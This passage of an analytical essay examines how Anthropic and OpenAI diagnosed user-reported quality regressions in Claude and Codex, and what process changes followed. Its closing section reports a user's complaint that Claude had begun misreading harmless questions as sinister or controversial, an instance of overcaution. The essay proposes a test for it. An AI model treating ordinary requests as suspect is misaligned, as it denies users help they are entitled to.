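Visible symptoms seem to speed up fixes. A stray Thai word in an English answer is obviously wrong, and Anthropic removed that fault in eight days. The missing variables made answers slow but still correct, and that bug lasted 100 days. With so few cases, though, other explanations are just as good. The stray characters and the length limit, which lasted only four days, both appeared when Anthropic was already starting an investigation.

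The comparison also understates how much a good report can help. Nearly all of the 100 days passed before anyone gave OpenAI a cause it could check quickly. Once the company had Fitch's write-up, it needed one day. In the 2025 Claude case, by contrast, Anthropic had plenty of reports by the end of August but still needed days to separate three faults.

### What the companies changed

Both companies concluded that their staff should use the same product as their customers. OpenAI moved every employee to the public setup in October 2025, during its investigation, and Anthropic promised in April 2026 that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This removes one reason for faults to stay hidden, but employees' habits and computers may still differ from customers'. At OpenAI, the missing variables went unfixed for another two months after the switch. A company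 could also test on machines set up like its customers' more unusual ones.

Attaching technical details to each report saves engineers from guessing. The server would have been the most useful detail for the Claude routing error, and the Codex version would have been the most useful for the missing variables. Neither would have been enough to find the lost-reasoning bug, which depended on how long the session had been idle. Software can record such details automatically, including recent pauses, active experiments and changed settings, without copying the user's conversation.

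Engineers can then compare the reports with a log of recent changes. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it lacked a clear way to connect rising complaints to its recent changes. Such a log helps only if it includes changes that nobody expects to affect quality. The load-balancing change was routine, the Codex security step was a precaution, and one of the experiments that hid the lost-reasoning bug altered only the display.

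Staged rollouts make such a log more useful, because complaints caused by a change should rise first among the users who got it first. Anthropic now plans to use staged rollouts, waiting periods and broader evaluations for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent.

Testing one explanation at a time is slower but gives clearer answers. The length limit did harm in combination with other prompt edits, so engineers could detect its effect by removing only that line from the full prompt. Adding the line to an older prompt might not have reproduced the harmful combination.

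Engineers can still investigate several possible causes at once. In October 2026, OpenAI described in a post how its engineers do this during incidents, using a fast mode of Codex. Reading logs in parallel does no harm, but changing several parts of the system at once makes the result hard to interpret. The post is about incidents in general, and quality complaints may be harder to investigate because there is often no error message to start from.

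On October 2, 2025, three weeks before it announced its investigation, OpenAI set up Codex to label new GitHub issues and look for duplicates. This saves time when more than 100 issues arrive a day, but a duplicate can contain better evidence than the original. Issues 8472 and 8945 both concerned missing variables, and the later one had the analysis that led to a fix within a day. If a triage system had closed the later issue as a duplicate, maintainers could have missed that analysis. Linking duplicates and putting the most reproducible one at the top is safer.

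### Complaints without a postmortem

These accounts make complaints look more reliable than they probably are. Suppose a company faces 20 waves of complaints, and five of them reflect a real fault. If it publishes explanations for four of those five and for one of the other 15, users will have been right in 80% of the published cases but in only 25% of all the waves. The GPT-4o rollback and the goblin episode are public because OpenAI found something to explain. The Codex report of October 2025 is unusual because OpenAI published it without having found a main cause.

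The companies also write these accounts themselves. Many users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a weaker model to save money, which Anthropic denied in both of its postmortems. The faults it describes fit the reported symptoms, but outsiders can't check the servers. None of the three accounts includes complaint counts that would show how much of the problem each fix removed.

Other complaints remain unexplained. In July, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the chatbot had become difficult to work with over the previous few weeks, often misreading harmless questions as sinister or controversial. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an investigation. The model may have become more likely to misread questions this way, Grush's questions may have changed, or a few bad conversations may have made the others seem worse. Anthropic could test the first possibility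 by giving the old and new models the same harmless questions and counting how often each misreads them. Publishing the result would be useful even if it showed no change.
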